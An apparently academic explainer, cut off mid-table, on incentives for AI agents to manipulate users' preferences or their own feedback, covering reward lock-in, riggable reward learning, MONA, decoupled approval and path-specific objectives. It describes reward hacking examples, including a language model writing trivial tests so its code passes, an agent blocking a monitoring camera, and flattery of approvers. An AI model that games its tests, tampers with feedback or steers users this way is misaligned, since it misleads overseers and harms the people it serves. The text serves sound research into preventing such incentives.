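Under all three assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, and this result needs only the first and third assumptions. The argument uses the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI). If later parameters don't affect the world, the score, or the actions the agent imagines taking, no path runs from the agent's present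 action through those parameters to its utility.

Privacy is often a reasonable assumption about a program, though it can fail. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. For a human user, the assumption is nearly always false. In a DR-MDP, privacy would mean that the next world state s′ does not depend on θ, but people click, buy, argue and cancel subscriptions because of what they want and believe. Bob's example satisfies the assumption only because it has a single world state, so his opinions cannot affect which state comes next. This is a large part of why initial reward looks so good in that example.

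The third assumption holds in every DR-MDP, because the reward functions do not depend on the person's next cognitive state. If a designer extended the reward function so that natural Bob could object to being converted, his later state would affect the reward directly, and the agent would have an ICI on that state. Bob might want this, but it would also give the agent a reason to prevent changes that he would later have been glad of.

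### Keeping Bob as the agent found him

Suppose Bob is already influenced when the agent starts. Initial reward then scores every step by influenced Bob's standards, so the best policy is to influence him at every step, for a total reward of 1,000 over ten steps. This prevents the recovery he would have made if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The term is adapted from "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society in place, but here it applies to one person over the course of an interaction.

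In this example, lock-in is a side effect. If somebody reset Bob's state to natural at every step while the agent kept showing him conspiracy theories, the total would still be 1,000, because the score depends only on the actions and the starting standard. The agent therefore has no ICI on his state, and a designer who checked only for direct incentives would find nothing wrong. Yet if Bob returned to his natural state by chance halfway through, the agent would ignore his new objections and convert him again.

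Learning a new reward model every month would not necessarily free Bob from the agent's influence. Once influenced, Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories in the monthly survey, and the new model will reflect that preference. Current-reward-function optimisation has the same problem because it updates the standard only after Bob changes, and the agent's actions keep him from changing.

Some people want their current preferences to bind them later. Alice asked her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, which is close to asking it to optimize initial reward. For both Alice and the influenced Bob, the objective ignores what the later self wants. Whether this protects or traps the person depends on which self's preferences were in place at the start.

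A fixed standard can also remove a beneficial direct incentive. Real-time reward gave the recommender that chooses between news and clickbait a reason to preserve the user's trust. Under initial reward, the trusting user scores every step and rates clickbait above news. The best policy is therefore to always show clickbait, because the user's disillusionment does not lower the agent's reward.

### The robot in front of the onions

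In the Overcooked kitchen, where a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do, real-time reward gave the robot a reason to block the plates until the player learned to like onions. Initial reward can reverse this incentive. Suppose the player starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates and the team's score, and wanders into a far corner that has nothing they want. They notice they could carry an onion back to a pot with almost no extra effort.

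Delivering that onion would move θ from 0 to ½. The player would then prefer to spend more time on onions and less on plates. The initial reward function would still give 1 point for each plate the player delivers and 0 for each onion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the robot has an incentive to block the player from picking up the onion or putting it in the pot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pair finish ten soups either way, at 25 points each. A player who keeps to plates delivers all ten, for a total of 250 + 10 = 260. A player who has discovered onions delivers six and leaves the rest to the robot, for a total of 250 + 6 = 256, so blocking the onion adds 4 points.

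This is a direct incentive. If the robot blocked the onion but the player's preference moved to ½ anyway, the player would deliver six plates and the total would fall to 256. The robot gains from the block because it preserves the preference, which determines what the player does. Carroll and colleagues write that initial reward removes "direct" influence incentives, but their kitchen example shows that it removes only those that do not depend on the person's behaviour.

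The incentive is also rather weak. If the new division of labour produced even one more soup, the total would be 275 + 6 = 281, and the robot would score higher by letting the player change. A robot that gave more weight to the player's original tastes relative to soup would have a stronger incentive to prevent the change.

### When the original self gets what it wanted

Initial reward can lead to lock-in, which keeps people as they were, but it can also push them away from their starting state. Carroll and colleagues show this with the Writer's Curse, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

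Suppose that ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each step of a poet's life, and that both Dereks give 0 to his present life. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the unhappy poet gives −10 to each step of the poet's life.

| Policy over ten steps | Scored by ambitious Derek | Scored by Derek as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Always encourage him | 100 | −80 |

Initial reward selects the second policy, and would do so even if the unhappy Derek scored each step at −1,000, because the calculation doesn't include his scores. The later self's loss therefore has no limit, which is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad as measured by real-time reward.

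Updating the standard at each step does not help Derek either. A current-reward-function agent encourages him while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy. If he then drifts back to his old life and ambition, the agent encourages him again, and the cycle repeats.

Derek's unhappiness is a side effect as long as it does not affect how much he writes. If unhappy poets tended to give up, his mood would affect the agent's reward through how much he writes, and the agent might raise that reward by hiding his rejection letters.

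Another example from the same paper shows the behaviour route more clearly. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his goal. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that his goal rises to three, and then he drinks two. His original reward function scores this at 0 a day, up from −1, but once anxious he scores it at −5. The assistant gets its reward by changing his goal, because he would have gone on drinking one unit if his goal had stayed at two.

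Someone could defend the assistant in Derek's case on the grounds that he knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway, and that achieving an ambition may improve a person's life more than pleasantness does. Carroll and colleagues label the outcome undesirable but acknowledge that such labels are normative judgements. The defence seems reasonable for an initial push, but it is harder to accept when the assistant keeps pushing for years while Derek asks it to stop.

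### A standard the designer chooses

If the starting self is a poor judge, the designer might pick a better one. Privileged reward scores every step with R_{θ*}, where θ* is a cognitive state that the designer considers correct. For example, θ* could be the person's state without their cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues also include in this category Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective can be defined even if nobody is ever in state θ*, because it uses only the scores that someone in that state would give.

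Choosing natural Bob as θ* solves the lock-in problem, because the agent then leaves Bob alone even if he starts out influenced. Carroll and colleagues do not object to privileged reward when the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but it is hard to know which function will do so.

| Person | Privileged standard | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Natural | Do nothing |
| Bob | Influenced | Always show conspiracy theories |
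| News reader | Trusting | Always show clickbait |
| News reader | Disillusioned | Always show news |
| Derek | Ambitious | Always encourage poetry |
| Derek | Unhappy | Leave him alone |

No simple rule determines which version of a user is the better judge. In Bob's case, it is the version the agent has not influenced. For the news reader, it is arguably the version already disappointed by clickbait, and an assistant guided by that version's preferences would never produce the clickbait that caused the disappointment.

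Privileged reward differs from initial reward only in replacing θ₀ with θ*, so the same routes are open. With ambitious Derek as θ*, the agent still turns him into someone else. In the kitchen, a designer might decide that the player should deliver plates and set θ* = 0 for a player who starts at ½. The robot could block the onions to get the player to deliver plates, which would move θ to ¼, then ⅛, and so on. Each step makes the player more willing to do what θ* rewards, so the robot has a direct incentive to move the player's θ toward the θ* the designer chose.

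Many developers may be using a privileged reward without having chosen one. When a reward model mixes the judgements of many people in different states of mind, Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the mixture as a privileged θ, which may not correspond to any actual person.

### Learning the standard while acting

So far the agent has had the fixed reward function from the beginning. If it must learn that function while it acts, its actions may affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of a learning process that are meant to prevent this.

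Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The process is uninfluenceable if the probabilities come from a rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

Under a fixed standard, the environment determines which reward function is right, or how likely each one is to be right, before the agent acts. The agent can only gather evidence about which environment it is in.

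Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let R̄(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if, from any point in an episode, the expected value of R̄ at the end of the episode is the same under every policy. The agent may affect what it learns in a particular episode, but it cannot shift the expected average in the direction it prefers.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its reward function. The answer "banker" gives the child a reward function that is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while "doctor" yields 1.

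| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

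With separate coin tosses, the child cannot favour banking on average, but the process is still influenceable. If it were uninfluenceable, each environment would fix the probability that banking is right, whichever parent the child asked. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", that probability would have to be 1 if the child asked the mother and 0 if the child asked the father. No single probability can equal both, so the child's choice of parent partly creates the answer.

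Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process can be matched, on a large enough set of environments, by an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. This result is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may use very odd reward functions. In the coin-toss example, if both parents would say "banker", the matching process assigns one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

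An unriggable process can still have very bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

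A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to give up reward by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, and knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking him earns 1, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would have earned more under both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). The child gives up a point under either function so that it will be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never does this under an unriggable process. For any riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which an optimal agent does.

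### What the person would have said

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent can write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the paper achieves nothing. Formally, the designer picks a default policy π and defines

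P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over all complete histories h.

The agent learns what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed π, and is free to act differently itself.

They tested this with Q-learning in a small grid. The father stands one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right. Money above the agent is worth 10 points to a banker, a stethoscope below it is worth 1 point to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that asks nobody counts each career's rewards at half weight. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table gives the values of the agents' learned policies.

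| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own expected score | Its score by the correct standard | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
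| Always the same as each other | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to hear her because only a spoken answer changes its reward function. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because it would prefer not to get the answer. The counterfactual learner doesn't walk over in the first case or avoid the question in the second.

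The correct standard here depends entirely on the default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, the counterfactual learner in the first row would have gone for the stethoscope. The construction lets the designer choose the answer instead of the agent, much as the inaction baseline does when we measure influence.

If an agent learned its reward function by asking Bob at the end of an episode, the process would be riggable, because the agent could convert him first. Using what Bob would have said at the end if the agent had done nothing gives natural Bob's reward function, even when he starts out influenced. Natural-shift reward applies a similar idea to every step. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, if a health assistant gives someone accurate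 news about their diet and they revise their goals as a result, the assistant may ignore the revision because they would not have made it if the assistant had kept quiet.

Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, which treats the user's true reward function as a hidden fact and the user's words and actions as evidence about it. This avoids choosing a default policy, but it assumes a single true function, which a person who changes may not have. The designer must also supply a model of how the evidence relates to the true function, because the agent never observes the true rewards and so cannot check the model against data. With either design, the agent may still have an incentive to gather more information than is good for the user. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone about their preferences.

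### Uninfluenceable learning and uninfluenceable people

An uninfluenceable learning process is different from an uninfluenceable person, whose cognitive state develops in the same way under every policy. Either can exist without the other. In the career example, the child may be unable to change the parents' views, but the learning process is still riggable when the parents disagree, because the child chooses which parent to ask. If Bob's agent takes its reward function from a letter he sealed last year, the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent can still convert Bob, who is very easy to influence.

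The agent may even have a direct incentive to influence its user. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from raising its score by steering what it learns about the reward, but it doesn't prevent the agent from influencing what the person does next. Everitt and colleagues' results for learning agents still assume privacy, meaning that the user's feedback, or the reward function learned from it, must not itself affect the world. If the reward written in the sealed letter is for a high score in the kitchen and plenty of plates, the robot has the same reason as before to stand in front of the onions.

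An unriggable learning process also requires its designers to get a great deal right in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user replaces the process, for instance with one that always returns the current reward function.

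## Shortening the agent's horizon

Changing a person often costs the agent reward now and brings more reward later. Natural Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100, and only influenced Bob's later scores make up for it. An agent that ignored those later scores would have no reason to accept the loss. This is the idea behind myopic optimisation, which credits each action only with its immediate reward. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, a myopic agent picks the action at each step t that maximises

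E[R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

This amounts to setting the horizon to 1 and replanning at every step. Natural Bob prefers inaction, so the agent leaves him alone no matter how long the interaction lasts.

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) gives the general reason. The action affects the person's next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁, but the agent's only utility is the reward at step t, which depends on θₜ. No path runs from the action through θₜ₊₁ to utility, so the agent has no ICI on the person's next state or any later one. This holds only if the person reacts to the step and scores it with the cognitive state they had before the action, and if training gives the action no credit for anything that happens afterwards. Neither condition is easy to meet in practice.

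Even when both conditions hold, side effects remain. The myopic agent keeps an already influenced Bob as he is, much as optimizing initial reward does, and it encourages ambitious Derek to become a poet without considering how he will feel later.

### Foresight from an approver

A purely myopic agent is bad at anything that takes preparation. A myopic tutor, for instance, would never set a tedious exercise that pays off next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to get the missing foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", and the agent chooses the action that maximises

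r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An ordinary agent replaces r^A with the expected sum of its later rewards. Both agents can act with the future in mind, but the ordinary agent learns what works from the rewards that follow, while the MONA agent learns what the overseer expects to work.

The main theorem concerns an agent that takes action aᵢ, which produces state sᵢ, in an episode that ends at step T.

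- The MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ and on the two rewards for that step, rᵢ^I and rᵢ^A, but not on any later state or reward.
- The ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.

The proof depends on which paths lead from the action to utility. For the ordinary agent, every reward from step i onwards is a utility node, and for every j ≥ i there is a path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ, so together these paths pass through all the later states. For the MONA agent, the only utility nodes are rᵢ^I and rᵢ^A, and the paths to them are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^I and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^A. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from a later state back to the rewards for step i, so no path through a later state reaches utility.

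If the graph has no relevant path, the theorem correctly rules out an incentive for any numbers that fit the graph. The theorem slightly overstates what follows when there is a path, which shows only that an incentive is possible.

If the approver is also the user, the theorem means that the agent gains nothing by making the user easier to please tomorrow. It may still gain by affecting the user's state of mind while they judge today's action.

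The theorem also leaves open what the approver should approve of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A equals the expected future reward under the best long-term policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole horizon. This is reassuring about the agent's abilities but not about Bob. Suppose that ten steps remain and the approver estimates future real-time reward:

| First action | Immediate reward | Approver's estimate of the next nine steps | Total |
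|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 700 | 710 |
| Influence | −100 | 900 | 800 |

The MONA agent converts Bob, although it has no ICI on his later states, because the approver has already calculated that converting him scores higher. If the approver uses natural Bob's scores for all ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and influence earns −10, so the agent leaves him alone. Under MONA, the approver therefore chooses which of Bob's selves to judge outcomes by.

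MONA also limits performance. If the approver bases r^A on how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert, but it can miss good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because monitoring and correcting those systems seemed sufficient.

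### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on agents that could make their own evaluation easier. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code and received a reward for the fraction of those tests that the code passed. Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training.

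They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the code later earned, while MONA credited them only with their own rating.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. Because long code carried a small penalty, this scored slightly higher than sorting the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents' programs returned a constant. The MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests.

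The tests in this experiment resemble the standards of a person whom the agent can influence. The agent affects the standard at the first step and benefits at the second from having made it easy to meet. The comparison is clean because both groups had the same feedback, but the experiment did not involve changing a person's mind. MONA also did not close every loophole, since an agent could still use the second step alone to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

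The other experiment used a grid, usually four by four, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second box adds more reward than the extra moves can subtract, so any agent that plans far enough ahead gets more reward by blocking the camera.

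Here the approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added. The agent learned to block the camera with longer planning horizons, but not with a horizon of 1. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, though the myopic agent avoided blocking better than it did with very noisy approval.

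Farquhar and colleagues also started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering that blocking works. However, the approver in this experiment already had the correct policy, so the results support the claim that a myopic agent will follow good approval but don't show where good approval of actions towards people would come from.

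### Approval that waits for the outcome

An overseer who wants to see what happens before approving an action could have a frozen copy of the model finish the task, then use the resulting reward as approval for the first action. The agent can't coordinate with its future self this way, because the frozen copy doesn't learn. But Farquhar and colleagues found that agents quickly learned to steer the frozen copy, and multi-step cheating returned.

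In the causal diagram, this kind of approval adds an arrow from later states to rᵢ^A, which creates the path that the theorem assumes is absent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest approver asks whether the action would help if the approver had to finish the job personally. A less restrictive approver predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it. Delegating the prediction to a market is riskier, because traders may foresee that a trick will earn reward and raise their estimate without mentioning the trick. Approval depends most on outcomes when the approver watches the whole episode and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

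Rewarding a chatbot for the user's satisfaction a month later is risky because the chatbot has had time to influence that satisfaction. Rewarding it when a reviewer predicts that a reply will do the user good is much safer.

Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply, so that pleasant but bad advice loses its appeal. This may well reduce flattery within a single reply, but it makes approval depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the proposal but would rather keep basing approval on foresight and find another remedy for flattery.

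### What one step is enough for

Some harmful influence increases reward immediately. In the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, a recommender with a horizon of one step (H = 1) shows clickbait to a trusting user, because the user's disillusionment comes later. If it plans at least two steps ahead and replans after each step, it always shows news to a trusting user, because it never reaches a last step.

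To see why, suppose a trusting user scores news at 10 and clickbait at 12, a disillusioned user scores them at 2 and 0, and one news item restores trust. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 14, while news followed by clickbait earns 22. The agent that looks two steps ahead therefore starts with news. When it replans at the next step, it faces the same choice and shows news again, so it averages 10 points a step. The myopic agent alternates between clickbait and news and averages 7.

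Shortening the agent's horizon removes its harmful incentives to influence the user, but it also removes its reason to preserve the user's trust. The myopic agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on that trust.

The opposite happens in Bob's case. The table shows what the agent does with a trusting reader and with natural Bob if it maximises real-time reward and replans at each step.

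| Steps planned ahead | Trusting news reader | Natural Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows clickbait | Leaves him alone |
| 2 | Shows news | Leaves him alone |
| 3 or more | Shows news | Converts him |

Looking two steps ahead happens to work for both, but nobody knows which horizon would work in a real product, or whether any would. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a recommender to learn to make people addicted. The earlier examples of incentives that appear and disappear show that no horizon is safe in general.

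Flattery of the approver also takes only one step, because the approver reads a reply before scoring it. The theorem on MONA does not remove this incentive, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method can't solve sycophancy. They add that letting the agent explain its action to the approver may make this kind of cheating more likely.

How much an agent can do in one step depends on how the designer defines a step. An agent can flatter the user in a single reply. If a step is an hour's conversation with one rating at the end, even a myopic agent can calm the user, win their confidence and then get a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them.

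### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where an action corrupts the feedback about itself. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to that feedback.

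Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in state s. The action the agent takes leads to a new state s′, which may distort the supervisor's feedback. The method assumes that this distortion adds the same amount, c_{s′}, to the score whichever action k the agent asks about, so the agent receives δ(s, k) + c_{s′}.

Suppose a supervisor scores an honest answer 8 and flattery 6, but adds 5 to every score after being flattered. An ordinary myopic agent gets feedback on the action it takes, so honesty earns 8, flattery earns 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, an agent that flatters half the time raises the supervisor's scores by 2.5 on average, whichever action it asks about. Honesty then averages 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and flattery 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. This preserves the true difference of 2, so the agent learns to be honest.

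The general proof is for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The distortion separates from the rest because s′ depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so an increase in some requires an equal decrease in others. The agent therefore learns, on average, as if the feedback had not been distorted.

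This guarantee covers the direction of the average update. It ensures that training reaches the best policy only in well-behaved problems, and training a typical neural network isn't one. Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which can converge to tampering if the designer doesn't correct for how often the agent asks about each action. In their experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents didn't and still performed the task well. The supervisor was a program whose approval already accounted for long-term consequences, and a human supervisor's approval must do the same for the guarantee to hold.

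The assumption about distortion is the weak point when it is applied to a person. It fits someone who has become a more generous scorer, but not someone whose tastes have changed. Converting Bob raises his score for "influence" by 200 and lowers his score for "do nothing" by 110, so no single c_{s′} describes the change.

We can work out what happens if a designer uses the method on him anyway. Suppose Bob starts each step natural, the agent influences him with probability p, and he answers the question afterwards. The average scores are:

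- −100 + 200p for a question about "influence"
- 10 − 110p for a question about "do nothing"

The score for "influence" is higher when p exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. An agent that starts below this level learns to leave Bob alone, while one that starts above it learns to convert him every time. This is still better than ordinary myopic training with the same late scoring, which always favours conversion.

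The method also does little about flattery in a reply that the supervisor has to read. Reading the reply distorts the score, so the distortion depends on k, which the assumption rules out.

### Systems that only look myopic

Many recommenders choose one item at a time and never plan a sequence, but they are not necessarily myopic. The number they maximise may be a prediction about the future, such as how long the user will keep watching in this session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results makes it equivalent to long-horizon reinforcement learning.

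Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted long-term metric if the system recommends item a to a user in situation s. The system shows the item with the highest Q̂, and the engineers record what follows and retrain the predictor on the new data. Retraining is policy evaluation, because it estimates how well the current policy does after each possible recommendation. Picking the item with the highest estimate is policy improvement. Alternating the two is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that converges to the optimal long-term policy if the estimates are accurate enough.

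Bob's three-step case shows how planning can emerge from a system that doesn't plan. Suppose the system starts by doing nothing, apart from occasional random trials, and the metric is the total real-time reward over the remaining steps.

1. After the first round of data, influencing natural Bob looks terrible. He gives the influence −100, then as influenced Bob he gives inaction −100, and then as natural Bob he gives it 10, for a total of −190. Doing nothing throughout earns 30. But the random trials also show that once Bob is influenced, another conspiracy video does better than inaction. The system learns to leave natural Bob alone and to show influenced Bob what he wants.
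2. After the second round, an influenced Bob goes on receiving conspiracy videos. Influencing natural Bob at the start now leads to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing still leads to 30. The system converts him.

The system only ever picked the highest predicted value. Its effective horizon is therefore that of the metric being predicted. A prediction of watch time in one session wouldn't reward changes whose benefits appear next month, but a prediction of whether the user will still be active next month would. In MONA's terms, such a predictor is an approver that has learned from outcomes.

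Carroll and colleagues describe the assumptions as mild but list several complications. Accurate estimates are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and real recommenders filter and rearrange items after scoring them. The argument also depends on the random trials, since a system that never showed Bob a second video after he was influenced might never learn how much he liked it. The argument shows where repeated retraining tends to lead, but it provides little evidence of how far a particular platform has gone.

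Selection between learners can have a similar effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they later receive, as a recommender does when it changes its users. Krueger et al. call an incentive "hidden" if the learner does not act on it, and "revealed" if a change in the training method leads the learner to do so.

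Their simplest test for myopic agents is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so, like converting Bob, it gives up reward now for more later. A myopic agent should always defect, so cooperation counts as failure. In a companion test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the current error but makes the other easier to predict next time.

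Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. Each one still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection process could favor learners for benefits beyond that reward.

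Failures occurred even when selection took place after every step. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit when selection compares the scores. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point once, then drops to −½, below the cooperators' score of 0.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and no selection, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It had mostly defected after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting. Without the specially chosen starting point used in these runs, the agent always learned to defect.

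The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives any later reward its actions produce. This eliminated the failures in Q-learning and brought cooperation in the populations close to the level of ordinary learners, except in populations of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

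Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, selecting among the learners every ten steps made predictions of clicks more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and sped up changes in who used the service. The extra influence appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders couldn't take advantage of the chance to influence users. Context swapping probably failed because the copies of the user population grew different from one another, so a learner that moved between them faced a different task each time. The changes in users were built into the simulation, so the results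 show that selection can amplify influence but don't measure how much influence real recommenders have.

Carroll and colleagues later cited Krueger and colleagues' result as a reason to doubt that a system is myopic just because its designers intended it to be. They also argued that retraining is another way long-term effects can come to shape the system's behavior. MONA tested myopic training on language models, but its experiments compared separate training runs and didn't select among them.

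A company that chooses between chatbot versions by comparing how many users each one retains is also running a selection process, even if it trains every version myopically. Each user normally stays with one version during the comparison, so a version that makes its users more dependent gets the credit for their return. Context swapping would move users between versions during the test, which would spread that credit across versions but also make it harder to measure any one version's long-term benefits.

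## Leaving the person's change out of the agent's calculation

Myopic training ignores every later benefit of an action, including benefits unrelated to changing anyone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues instead propose keeping the agent's long horizon but leaving out of its objective any reward that an action earns by changing the person.

They divide the state of the world into two parts. The delicate part, Z, contains whatever the agent should not use as a means to reward, such as a user's mood or political beliefs. The robust part, S, contains everything else, such as the items the user has saved. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and the reward can depend on both. To score a possible action a, the designer takes four steps:

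1. Choose a default action, ā, and a policy, π, for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the agent took ā.
3. Work out how everything else would develop if the agent took a, using the delicate values from step 2 wherever the real ones would have mattered.
4. Add up the reward.

The score is U_{π, Z_ā, a} in the nested counterfactual notation introduced earlier. The objective is "path-specific" because it counts the effect of a on reward only along causal paths that avoid Z.

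### A recommender over two days

Suppose a recommender earns one point per click over two days, and its designer treats the user's mood as delicate. The user starts calm, but seeing inflammatory posts on the first day makes them angry on the second. In a day of ordinary posts, a calm user clicks on three and an angry user clicks on four. In a day of inflammatory posts, a calm user clicks on two and an angry user clicks on six.

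The recommender has a third option on the first day, which is to show a practical guide. The guide gets two clicks and leaves the user calm, but the user saves it, which brings two extra clicks the next day. On the second day, the recommender shows whichever kind of post suits the user's mood. The default action is to show ordinary posts.

| First day's choice | Clicks on day one | Clicks on day two, real mood | Ordinary agent's total | Clicks on day two, default mood | Path-specific total |
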